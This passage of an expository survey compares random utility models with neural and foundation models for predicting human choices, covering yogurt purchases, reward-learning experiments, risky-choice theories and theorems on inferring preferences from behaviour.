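A person's earlier choices are usually more informative than their demographic characteristics, and a random utility model can use those choices too. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared a mixed logit with a new kind of flexible model on supermarket purchase records of 98 people who repeatedly chose among four brands of yogurt. The data include each brand's price and whether it was advertised in a newspaper.

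The mixed logit was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's taste coefficients from their own purchases and the distribution of tastes across the population. The fewer purchases a person has made, the closer their estimates stay to the population average.

The flexible model, TabPFN, is a tabular foundation model. Its developers trained this transformer once on a large collection of artificial prediction problems. Liu and Zhang gave it the earlier yogurt purchases as input and used it to predict the later ones, without changing its weights. They held out each person's last three purchases, 294 in all.

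| Model | Knows who is buying | Hit rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the same tastes for everyone | No | 47.6% | 1.153 |
| TabPFN | No | 48.3% | 1.115 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit | Yes | 74.5% | 0.725 |
| TabPFN | Yes | 77.2% | 0.648 |

Letting tastes vary between buyers raised the random utility model's hit rate by 27 percentage points. Replacing the mixed logit with TabPFN added less than 3 more, or 8 of the 294 purchases. Comparing only the plain logit with the TabPFN version that had information about the buyer would have made the 30-point gain look like an advantage of machine learning, although a random utility model can achieve nearly all of it.

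Even the small remaining gap is uncertain. Liu and Zhang tried 37 versions of TabPFN with information about the buyer and highlighted the one that did best on the held-out purchases. Selecting a version this way tends to exaggerate its advantage. Five people account for about 91 percent of the difference in log loss between the two methods. For the typical person, the two methods had the same hit rate.

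Which model predicts better also depends on how many purchases a person has on record. TabPFN did better for people with 11 to 20 purchases, predicting 79.8 percent of their held-out choices correctly against 68.7 percent for the mixed logit, and for those with 21 to 40. The mixed logit did better for people with ten or fewer and for those with more than 40. With very little history, the mixed logit's estimate of the population's tastes is useful, and with a long history it can estimate a person's own tastes quite precisely. Liu and Zhang suggest that in between, its assumption that tastes are normally distributed pulls the estimates for unusual people too far towards the average. Further training on the yogurt data helped TabPFN most for people with the shortest histories, for whom it then slightly outperformed the mixed logit.

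TabPFN was also faster, taking about 4 seconds instead of 70. Liu and Zhang recommend it for prediction, but not as a replacement for random utility models for interpreting choices or forecasting the effects of a change. They leave extracting price responses from its predictions to future work.

Like the dormitory study, Liu and Zhang's study lacks the simplest baseline. It doesn't report how often a rule that repeats the last purchase would have been right. Among people with more than 40 purchases, the mixed logit predicted 95 percent of the held-out choices correctly, so many of them must have bought the same brand nearly every time. Liu and Zhang's models also ignore the order of a person's purchases, so they cannot separate a lasting taste for a brand from the habit of buying it.

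## Evidence from laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the options, their payoffs and what participants can learn about them. The payoffs can vary independently of people's tastes, whereas in the energy game they did not. The researcher also knows which payoffs each person had seen before each choice. This makes it easier to check whether a model that predicts choices well also captures the reasons for them.

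### Choosing between two buttons

Many experiments ask people to choose again and again between options whose payoffs they have to discover. Psychologists often model these choices with Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn from rewards. The model keeps a value $Q$ for each option. After a choice that brings a reward $r$, it moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards $r$:

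$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, a button's value rises from 0.10 to 0.28 when the participant wins a snack, which counts as a reward of 1. The model then multiplies the values by a coefficient $\beta$ and applies the softmax. Q-learning is therefore a logit model in which an option's utility is the reward the person expects from it. As in any logit, the size of $\beta$ confounds how much the person wants the reward with how consistently they choose.

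*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) compared an LSTM with models of this kind. The participants were 34 healthy people, 34 with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder, who pressed one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. The task had 12 blocks of 40 seconds, and participants made 100 to 115 choices in a typical block. In each block, one button paid out with probability 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08 and the other with probability 0.05, and participants had to find out which was better.

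The LSTM's input was the previous choice and whether that choice had won a snack. The researchers compared it with plain Q-learning, a version with an added tendency to repeat or alternate, a more general version with several values and learning rates for each button, and a logistic regression on up to 18 past choices and rewards. Unlike the logit models in the dormitory study, these models could also use a person's history. The researchers trained separate models for each group and tested them on one left-out person at a time.

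The LSTM predicted best in all three groups. Its log loss was lower than that of the next-best model, logistic regression, by about 0.07 for healthy people, 0.11 for people with depression and 0.13 for people with bipolar disorder. These figures probably overstate the LSTM's advantage a little, because the researchers chose the network's size and length of training using the same people they tested it on.

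The behaviour that plain Q-learning missed illustrates why it is hard to infer utilities from choices. People in the healthy and depressed groups were about 11 percentage points less likely to press the same button again after it had paid out than after it had not. In plain Q-learning, a win can only raise a button's value, so the model predicts the opposite. If the choices directly reflected utilities, winning a chocolate would have made the button less attractive. Yet the same people pressed the better button more often overall. They were less likely to switch after a win if the button had already paid out several times, as the better button usually had.

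The network also learned a pattern of switching between buttons that none of the competing models captured. In the depressed and bipolar groups, 37 and 45 percent of runs on one button, respectively, consisted of a single press, compared with 17 percent in the healthy group. Participants in these two groups also tended to follow a run on one button with a run of similar length on the other. The logistic regression and the general version of Q-learning could reproduce single-press alternation to some extent, but not alternation between longer runs. Learning this pattern improves predictions of the next press but gives no information about how much participants like chocolate.

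People with depression or bipolar disorder chose the better button less often than healthy people. They may have wanted the snacks less, learned more slowly or chosen less consistently, and a model can predict their presses well without identifying which of these explanations is right. Participants rated the snacks beforehand on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 3.1 in the healthy group, 2.6 in the bipolar group and 2.0 in the depressed group, but these differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.09$), and none of the models used the ratings.

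Dezfouli and colleagues also tried to infer each person's diagnosis from which group's network best predicted that person's choices. This method was right for 52 percent of people, compared with 50 percent using the general version of Q-learning and 46 percent using logistic regression. The network's clear advantage in predicting presses therefore hardly helped to tell the groups apart. The researchers add that a network may use early choices to infer whether the participant is a fast or slow learner, which would improve its later predictions through a process that does not occur in the participant's mind.

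### Playing against other people

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Lin and colleagues collected 168,386 decisions from eight published studies in which people played the game repeatedly for money, and extracted 8,257 sequences of nine rounds. Their LSTM, again with two layers of five units, used both players' previous moves to predict the next ones. They compared it with an autoregression, which forecasts each move as a weighted sum of recent moves, and a logistic regression from earlier work that also used the settings of the game.

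The mean squared error was 0.12 for the LSTM, 0.18 for the autoregression and 0.75 for the logistic regression. The LSTM also matched how often people cooperated in each round, while the autoregression predicted far too much cooperation. The logistic regression's error looks wrong. By the usual definition, forecasting 50 percent every time gives an error of 0.25, so the logistic regression did much worse than guessing, even though it had been the best available method for this game. It was probably set up or scored incorrectly, which leaves the autoregression as the only informative comparison.

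For the Iowa Gambling Task, Lin and colleagues pooled 617 people from ten studies and used 95 draws from each person. The error was 0.011 for the LSTM and 0.015 for the autoregression. These errors are strangely small for predictions of single draws, since giving each of the four decks a probability of 25 percent would produce an error of about 0.19. They may have been calculated from averages over many people. In several versions, the network also predicted too few draws from one of the losing decks and too many from the other. The two decks lose the same amount on average, but one has frequent losses and the other has rare losses of 1,250 dollars. A network that isn't given the payoffs cannot directly learn how people react to those rare losses.

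Neither comparison included a reinforcement-learning model. Even a perfect forecast of choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be enough to determine the players' utilities, because people may cooperate out of concern for the other player or because they expect to profit from cooperation in later rounds. A person who defects may be selfish or may expect the other player to defect.

### Networks small enough to read

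A network with one or two units has so little memory that a researcher can plot everything it does. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted such networks to individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate memory list. For the animal data, the paper compared them with more than 30 models from the literature, including many versions of Q-learning and several Bayesian models, which update beliefs about which option is currently the good one.

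In the three animal tasks, networks with two to four units predicted about as well as larger ones and better than the classical models. The fair measure of a model's size is the number of quantities it carries from one choice to the next, such as the two values in Q-learning. A network with a given number of units predicted better than every classical model that carried the same number of quantities, but it has many more fixed parameters, typically 40 to 80 for one or two units compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model.

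Fitting those parameters took between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal before the networks outperformed the classical models. The three human tasks had between 918 and 1,961 participants, but each person made only 150 to 200 choices. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on all participants, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large network's probabilities. For one mouse, the same method reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. In the human tasks, networks of two to four units again outperformed classical models of the same size, but the best predictions came from networks with 5 to 20 units, which are much harder to interpret.

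For example, a network with a single unit that chooses between A and B stores all its information about the past in one number, the log odds of choosing A. The researchers plot how each kind of outcome changes this number, depending on its starting value. For one monkey, unrewarded choices pulled the log odds back towards zero, or indifference, as they do in Q-learning. In the Bayesian model, however, a failure of A is evidence that B is now the good option, so the log odds move past zero.

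In the network with two units, the researchers found a pattern that none of the classical models included. When an option went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. They added this rule to Q-learning, and the revised model predicted almost as well as the network. This is the most convincing use of a recurrent network in the laboratory studies, because the researchers used it to find an explicit hypothesis that they could test separately.

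Ji-An and colleagues call the log odds a preference, but a tendency to repeat the last choice or favour the left side changes them just as an expected reward does. The plots can help separate these influences, since reward and repetition produce different patterns, but they don't show which of the two a person would want to count as a preference.

### Choices that stay unpredictable

A flexible network can also help estimate how much of the random part of utility is really random. If the noise in a simple model is mostly structure missing from the model, a network should be able to predict part of it. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,392 people who played games on two slot machines with different average payoffs. In each game, people had to play a specified machine in each of the first four rounds, and then had either one free choice or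 six. With six, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile, because a better estimate of its payoff is useful for later choices.

People's next choice was harder to predict when they had six choices ahead of them. The table gives the percentage of first free choices that each kind of model predicted correctly, with an average over several network designs.

| Model | One free choice | Six free choices |
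|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same coefficients for everyone | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Networks, without the person's identity | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Logistic regression, separate coefficients for each person | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Networks, with the person's identity | 81.9 | 75.9 |

Networks that weren't given the person's identity had almost the same accuracy as a logistic regression with a few coefficients. Those given it did 2 points better, but the gap between short and long games remained. The gap also appeared in the first game people played, and giving recurrent networks the earlier games didn't remove it. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the extra variability is truly random. The networks' failure to find a pattern in this variability is a good reason to doubt that a larger network would predict most of it, but it doesn't prove that there is no pattern, since a choice may depend on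 things the experiment didn't record, such as a lapse of attention.

Choices are noisier in the long games, so a logit fitted only to them would have a smaller coefficient on the payoffs than one fitted to the short games. The coefficients differ because of scale, which does not show that people care less about money when they have more chances to earn it.

### Taking the rewards away

An ablation tests what a network relies on by removing part of its input and measuring how much worse it predicts. If a network trained on human choices predicts nearly as well without the rewards as input, one might conclude that the people paid little attention to rewards.

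*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow, because earlier choices contain information about earlier rewards. Suppose a commuter takes the bus for a week whenever the train has been late, and has no other reason to take the bus. A network without any record of delays can still predict the commuter's choices quite well, because several bus trips in a row are a sign that the train was late.

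To measure the effect, Xie simulated choosers so that the reasons for their choices would be known. In one task, they chose 200 times among four options with drifting payoffs. They learned values as in Q-learning, picking the best option 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. A weight between 0 and 1 determined how much the rewards counted relative to a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The predictors were GRUs, transformers and a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter language model LLaMA.

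With the weight at 1, only rewards affected the choices. LLaMA had a log loss of 0.39 when trained on choices and rewards. When trained on choices alone, its log loss was 0.48, still far better than the 1.39 of random guessing.

Xie then tested the networks trained with rewards after replacing each simulated chooser's rewards with those another had received. With the swapped rewards, the true rule's log loss rose by 2.07, because it now predicted quite different choices. The loss rose by only 0.46 for the GRU, 0.19 for LLaMA and 0.08 for the transformer. The networks' increases were therefore a very poor measure of how much the choosers cared about rewards.

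The next table compares the accuracy of the predictions with the accuracy of the response to the swap. To calculate the response error, Xie took the absolute difference between the predicted change in each option's probability and the change under the true rule, added these up over the four options and halved the total. The last row shows a simple reward-learning model with the same learning rate for everyone.

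| Model | Log loss with the real rewards | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple reward learning | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple model made the worst predictions but had the most accurate response. This pattern did not hold in another task, where the simulated choosers searched a grid of 25 squares for high payoffs and LLaMA did better than the simple model on both measures. The simple model also had an advantage in the task with four options, because its learning rule was the one the choosers used. Xie presents the result as a counterexample to an inference, not as evidence about any group of people.

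The swap also creates unusual histories, in which someone keeps choosing an option that seems to pay badly. Few such histories appear in the training data, so the network's response to them is partly extrapolation. The same difficulty affects the method for extracting a value of time from a recurrent network, because that method changes one input while holding the recorded choices fixed. If the network has learned to infer some of the effect of fares from past choices, its response to a changed fare will be too weak. The ratio of the time effect to the fare effect would still be right if both were too weak in the same proportion, but training does not ensure this.

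### Searching for a theory of risky choice

When people make one-off choices between gambles, they have nothing to learn from earlier rounds, and the question is how they combine payoffs and probabilities. A common assumption is that people value gamble $A$, which pays $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, at

$$V(A) = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i),$$

where $u$ is the utility of a payoff and $\pi$ is the weight that a person gives to a probability. In expected utility theory, $\pi(p)$ is just $p$. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, allows people to give too much weight to small probabilities and to mind losses more than they enjoy gains. The choice probabilities then follow from $V$ through the logit formula.

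Researchers have proposed many specific curves for $u$ and $\pi$. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to find the curves instead. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. In an example from the data page *choices13k*, one gamble pays 26 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 1, while the other pays 21 with probability 0.95 and otherwise pays 23. Participants faced each pair five times, and the models predicted the average share of choices that went to each gamble.

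The researchers began with a network that could learn only the curve $u$, then removed restrictions step by step. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority would choose.

| What the model can learn | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Utility of payoffs | 81.4 |
| Utility of payoffs and weights of probabilities | 82.3 |
| Any function of both gambles together | 84.8 |
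| A mixture of two utility curves and two weighting curves | 84.2 |

The learned curves resembled those in the literature. Utility rose more slowly as payoffs grew, and losses and gains had different effects. With as little data as earlier studies had, the classic formulas predicted better than the networks. The learned utility curve overtook the classic formulas once it had about a quarter of the data. None of the 21 other theories tested from the literature predicted better than prospect theory.

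The largest improvement came from letting a gamble's score depend on the other gamble in the pair. Peterson and colleagues take this to mean that people value a gamble differently depending on what it is paired with. If so, a gamble has no single utility, just as the fast train has none in the decoy effect.

Differences between people could also explain the improvement, because the models predicted averages over participants. Suppose half of the participants prefer gamble A to B by 2 units of utility, and B to C by 2 units, while the other half are indifferent between all three. Every participant has fixed utilities. On average, 69 percent choose A over B, 69 percent choose B over C, and 74 percent choose A over C. A logit with one fixed utility for each gamble that fitted the first two percentages would predict 83 percent for the third. A network that takes both gambles as input would fit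 all three percentages, and the improvement would look like an effect of context. Peterson and colleagues repeated the study with 1,000 new problems and found similar results when they scored the models on individual participants, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. A mixed logit version of prospect theory would have been a more direct test.

The unrestricted network is hard to interpret, so the researchers looked at the problems where it did better than the classic theories. In many of these, one gamble's payoffs were all better than the other's. People sometimes pick the worse gamble even then, which is more plausibly a mistake than a preference. The mixture model in the table's last row therefore gives such problems one fixed probability of error. For all other problems, it blends two utility curves and two probability weighting curves. Only one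 of the utility curves penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains, and only one of the weighting curves exaggerates small probabilities. The blend depends mainly on the payoffs, such as the largest and the smallest. This model is as accurate as the unrestricted network and needs less data, and a reader can inspect its four curves.

The researchers needed their knowledge of the field to find this model, and no general procedure can be relied on to do the same. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose a buyer accepts a car if it has at least a certain number of features from a private list. A computer can quickly find a weighted sum of all the features that fits the buyer's decisions if the weights can be any numbers. But finding a list that fits means restricting every weight to 0 or 1, and this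 problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. An accurate predictor can therefore be easy to find even when the simple rule behind the choices is hard to find. The result concerns the worst case, and particular psychological rules may be easier to find.

### New people and new gambles

Peterson and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same broad collection. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, examined how well models perform when moved from one experiment to another. They gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated the certain sum of money they considered as good as a gamble with two possible payoffs, so the models predicted these sums rather than choices.

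The economic models were expected utility and a four-parameter version of prospect theory. The flexible models were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the most similar gambles in the data. For predictions within a single group of participants, both flexible models had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and the error of expected utility was 1.21 times that of the random forest.

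The researchers then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the new group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. Across pairs of groups, the middle 90 percent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its worst scores were much higher than those of prospect theory.

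The paper explains the failures with an example. Suppose the only data are that people value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly. For a new gamble with a 10 percent chance of 20 dollars and otherwise 10 dollars, expected utility theory predicts a value of just under 11 dollars, whereas the tree predicts 3 dollars, as it would for any gamble, because 3 is the only value it was trained on.

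If this is the reason, flexible models should do as well as economic ones when the people are new but the gambles are familiar. One of the 14 papers made it possible to test this because it used almost the same gambles in 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models in some of these countries and tested them in others, the two kinds of model had indistinguishable errors. In the full data, the forest did worst after training on one of the three groups in which every gamble had the same two prizes. The gap between the flexible and economic models also narrowed when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one.

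The economic models therefore do better because they extrapolate better to new options. Their advantage is not evidence that flexible models fit the quirks of particular people. The study did not test neural networks, which may extrapolate better than a random forest, as a neural network did in the simulated transport choices.

### One model for many experiments

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on human choices from many psychology experiments. Centaur takes a written transcript of an experiment as input, including the instructions, the options and everything the participant has seen and chosen so far, and predicts the participant's next response. A recurrent network usually must be retrained for each task, but Centaur can make predictions for any experiment that can be described in words.

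Critics have mainly asked where Centaur's accuracy comes from. Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued in 2025 that Centaur may have learned a shortcut, using patterns in a participant's earlier choices instead of the task itself. This concern led to the ablation experiments described above, although they used the basic LLaMA model, not Centaur. In 2026, Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet removed parts of the input and changed the order of trials for language models trained in a similar way to Centaur. They found that the models relied on different information in different tasks, so the shortcut may be a serious problem only in some experiments.

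In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) object to the way researchers score such models. The model receives the participant's real history before each prediction, so its earlier errors don't affect its later predictions. This can be misleading. For example, the rule "repeat the last choice" may predict most of a person's choices when it is given their real previous choice each time, but it would choose the same option forever if it had to use its own.

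Dezfouli and colleagues had run the harder test, in which their trained networks played the button game alone. Healthy people pressed the better button 27 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 19 points for the network trained on their choices. For people with depression, the figures were 15 and 6. The networks had learned to find the better button, but did so less successfully than the people whose choices they were trained on.

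Cao and colleagues trained a separate GRU for each of 25 psychological tasks, including memory tests, bargaining games and gambling tasks, with data from more than 500 people per task. They tested the networks on people whose data they had not used for training. The networks beat random guessing in all 23 tasks with distinct response options, by an average of 38 percentage points. In 16 tasks, the researchers also compared the networks with people on broader patterns, such as how quickly choices adapt when the better option changes. The networks stayed within 6 percentage points of the human curves in 14 of these tasks and within 9 in the other two.

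This shows that one fairly simple design can predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment, but random guessing is a weak benchmark. In a memory test, most people answer correctly most of the time, so a rule that always gives the correct answer would also comfortably beat random guessing. The researchers use the trained networks to measure how humanlike the choices of AI agents are, including in situations that no participant reached, where there are no human choices to check the measurements against.

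### Snacks, points and small sums

In most of these tasks, researchers assume they know what people want. A model of the button game assumes that participants want snacks, and estimates how quickly they learn where the snacks are and how consistently they go after them. With only one kind of reward, the model has no second taste coefficient to divide by, so it can't estimate an equivalent of the value of time. Its accuracy is evidence about learning, but shows little about preferences except that people usually moved towards the reward. The gambling experiments come closer to measuring preferences, because people have to trade one thing they want, such as a higher payoff, for another, such as a lower risk.

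The speed of some tasks is another reason for caution. Participants in the button game pressed nearly three times a second. Their alternating runs may come from the rhythm of their fingers, and probably don't reflect changes in which snack dispenser they preferred.

The stakes are also low. Peterson and colleagues paid participants for one randomly selected gamble. If someone answers 100 questions under this rule, choosing a gamble worth 5 dollars less on average lowers their expected payment by only 5 cents, which may not justify the effort of working out which gamble is better. Some of what a model learns as a preference for simple or familiar gambles may therefore reflect a reasonable decision not to do the arithmetic.

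The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that attitudes to small gambles can't simply be scaled up to large ones. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, and would do so however rich they were. If this person maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar less than the one before, the last dollar they could win must be worth at most ten elevenths as much as the last dollar they could lose. The value of a dollar then falls by at least an eleventh for every 210 dollars of wealth. Someone 21,000 dollars richer would value an extra dollar less than a ten-thousandth as much, which is absurd. So people who refuse such bets must have some other reason, such as a dislike of losses in themselves. Advice about a mortgage or a pension would be ridiculous if it were based on a utility curve that ignores this reason, even if the curve fits laboratory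 gambles quite well.

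## Simulations and proofs about recovering the true utilities

Researchers can't observe people's true utilities, so even a carefully controlled experiment can't show directly whether a model has inferred them correctly. Asking people to report their utilities doesn't solve the problem. As Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality*, the reports may also contain errors, and correcting for those takes further assumptions. Researchers therefore simulate choosers whose utilities they set and check whether a method recovers those utilities. They also prove theorems about what any method could infer from choices.

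### Three explanations for one train trip

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a decision rule, which takes the rewards as input and gives an action for every situation. The rule includes all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A reward function and rule fit the person if the rule, applied to the rewards, produces the observed behaviour.

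Suppose the commuter takes the train. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| Commuter | Reward of train | Reward of bus | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lower reward |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Take the train, whatever the rewards |

If the railway closed, the rational commuter would be worse off, the anti-rational one would be better off, and the third wouldn't mind.

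More observations don't help. Suppose the commuter takes the bus during track repairs. The rational explanation still fits if the commuter's actual choice in each situation has a reward of 1 and every other option has 0. The anti-rational explanation fits if the signs are reversed, and the third rule becomes a list of what the commuter does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because the rule may ignore the rewards. Ambiguity also arises with perfectly rational agents, but it is less severe because sufficiently varied environments can mostly remove it.

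The logit model has the same problem. Reversing the signs of the commuter's two taste coefficients and of the scale $\mu$ changes neither the probability of choosing the train nor the value of time. But the commuter described by the reversed signs enjoys delay and expense, and tends to pick the option they like less. Analysts exclude this commuter by assuming that $\mu$ is positive, an assumption that no choice data could confirm.

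A wrong guess about a person's reward function could do a lot of harm. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to serve the person can't avoid this risk by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

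When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, and the idea of the anti-rational commuter seems oddly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the true explanation has a million characters, and the instruction "apply the rule to the rewards" takes 100. Adding the instruction to that program gives a program for the person's behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour has at most 1,000,100 characters.

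A program for the behaviour needs only a short addition to become a program for any of the three explanations in the table. The third, for instance, adds only the instruction "ignore the rewards and do this". If that takes another 100 characters, the total is at most 1,000,200. The same reasoning works starting from any other explanation that fits the behaviour, including the simplest, so these three are always almost as simple as the simplest one.

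A short instruction can reverse the sign of every reward and make the rule act on the negative of the rewards it receives, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of complexity that count running time, and the problem remained.

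They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complicated than the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of human error contains a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. The argument is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. A reward function and its opposite are nearly tied in simplicity, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

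### Assumptions, other data and known goals

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Few people would object to assuming that commuters usually avoid delay. The theorem matters more for subtler errors, where reasonable people disagree about whether a choice was a mistake.

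A specific assumption about errors can be enough to identify preferences. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that two mental systems, one of them deliberate, influence every choice at once. Choices between pairs of options can't reveal the deliberate ranking, because they mix the two systems' effects. Adding a third option changes the choice probabilities in a way that does reveal it, and the model can then predict choices from larger menus. However, *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses three other models of imperfect choice that typically leave several possible preferences, even with data on choices from every menu. When a model does identify preferences, their accuracy depends on how well it describes the errors.

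*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) uses the values a person states as well as their choices, and treats both as noisy measures of the same preference. If the preference is stable, only some combinations of the two are possible, so the analyst can test for stability. The test still needs assumptions about the noise in each measure.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These motives correspond to exactly opposite rewards, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer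 program, a researcher could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human, the researcher would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

A simpler test would be to watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This relies on expecting her to choose well in that situation, much as inferring a tennis player's beliefs relies on the player's obvious wish to win. The theorem still applies, because someone has to decide that Alice chooses well there. She must also want the same things there as elsewhere.

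### False beliefs and temptation

The choice model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes two kinds of error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also discount the future inconsistently, dividing the utility of an outcome $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, 100 dollars today counts as 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the 100. If both payments come 30 days later, they count as 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the 110, but changes their mind on the day the 100 becomes available.

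In the main example, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive person who prefers the café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated person with the same preferences foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. An observer who assumed that people choose well apart from random noise would conclude that the naive person prefers doughnuts, and would have no good explanation for the sophisticated person's detour.

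The method calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on the third, by the long route. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, although they chose it less often. When inconsistent discounting was left out of the model, the method inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

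A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how much noise the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Evans and colleagues compared the result with human opinion instead of known utilities. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to half to show clear agreement. Other experiments in the study support the method better. When 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both kinds of route. Other people, who lacked this information, more often suggested a false belief or a preference between the doughnut shops, as the method did. The method seems to interpret behaviour roughly as people do, but people may share the same misconceptions about each other.

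*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also applies this approach to AI systems. It uses the models' decisions in a multi-round game to estimate their preferences together with their discounting, tendency to repeat actions, and lapses. Estimating everything at once means uncertainty about the errors also increases the uncertainty about the preferences.

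### Stable utilities behind a decoy effect

A psychological theory that Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016 explains how a decoy can change people's choices even if their utilities are fixed. According to the theory, people perceive their utilities imprecisely, so they also compare the options one attribute at a time. If the railway adds a train that is slower and more expensive than the fast one, the comparisons on speed and price both favour the fast train. This is evidence that the fast train is a good option, so a sensible person with uncertain impressions of its utility would raise their estimate.

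*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this theory to infer utilities from choices. The choice probabilities have no usable formula, so the team trained two neural networks on simulated choices. One estimates how good each option would seem to a person with given utilities and perceptions, and the other predicts what the person would choose. The researchers compared this cognitive model with a plain logit and with a logit whose taste coefficients shift with the menu's average attributes. They also tested the cognitive model with shifting coefficients.

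One data set contained choices about which of two American voting districts looked more compact. The "utility" is how compact a district seems, which is a judgement rather than a preference. Other participants had ranked six sets of districts directly, so the researchers could check the inferred utilities against those rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

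| Model | Total log loss on held-out choices | Agreement with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3432 | 0.162 |
| Logit with shifting coefficients | 3305 | 0.286 |
| Cognitive model | 3371 | 0.622 |
| Cognitive model with shifting coefficients | 3276 | 0.525 |

The logit with shifting coefficients predicted choices better than the cognitive model, but its utilities matched the participants' rankings on about 64 percent of pairs of districts, compared with 81 percent for the cognitive model. Adding shifting coefficients to the cognitive model improved its predictions but, if anything, made its utilities slightly worse.

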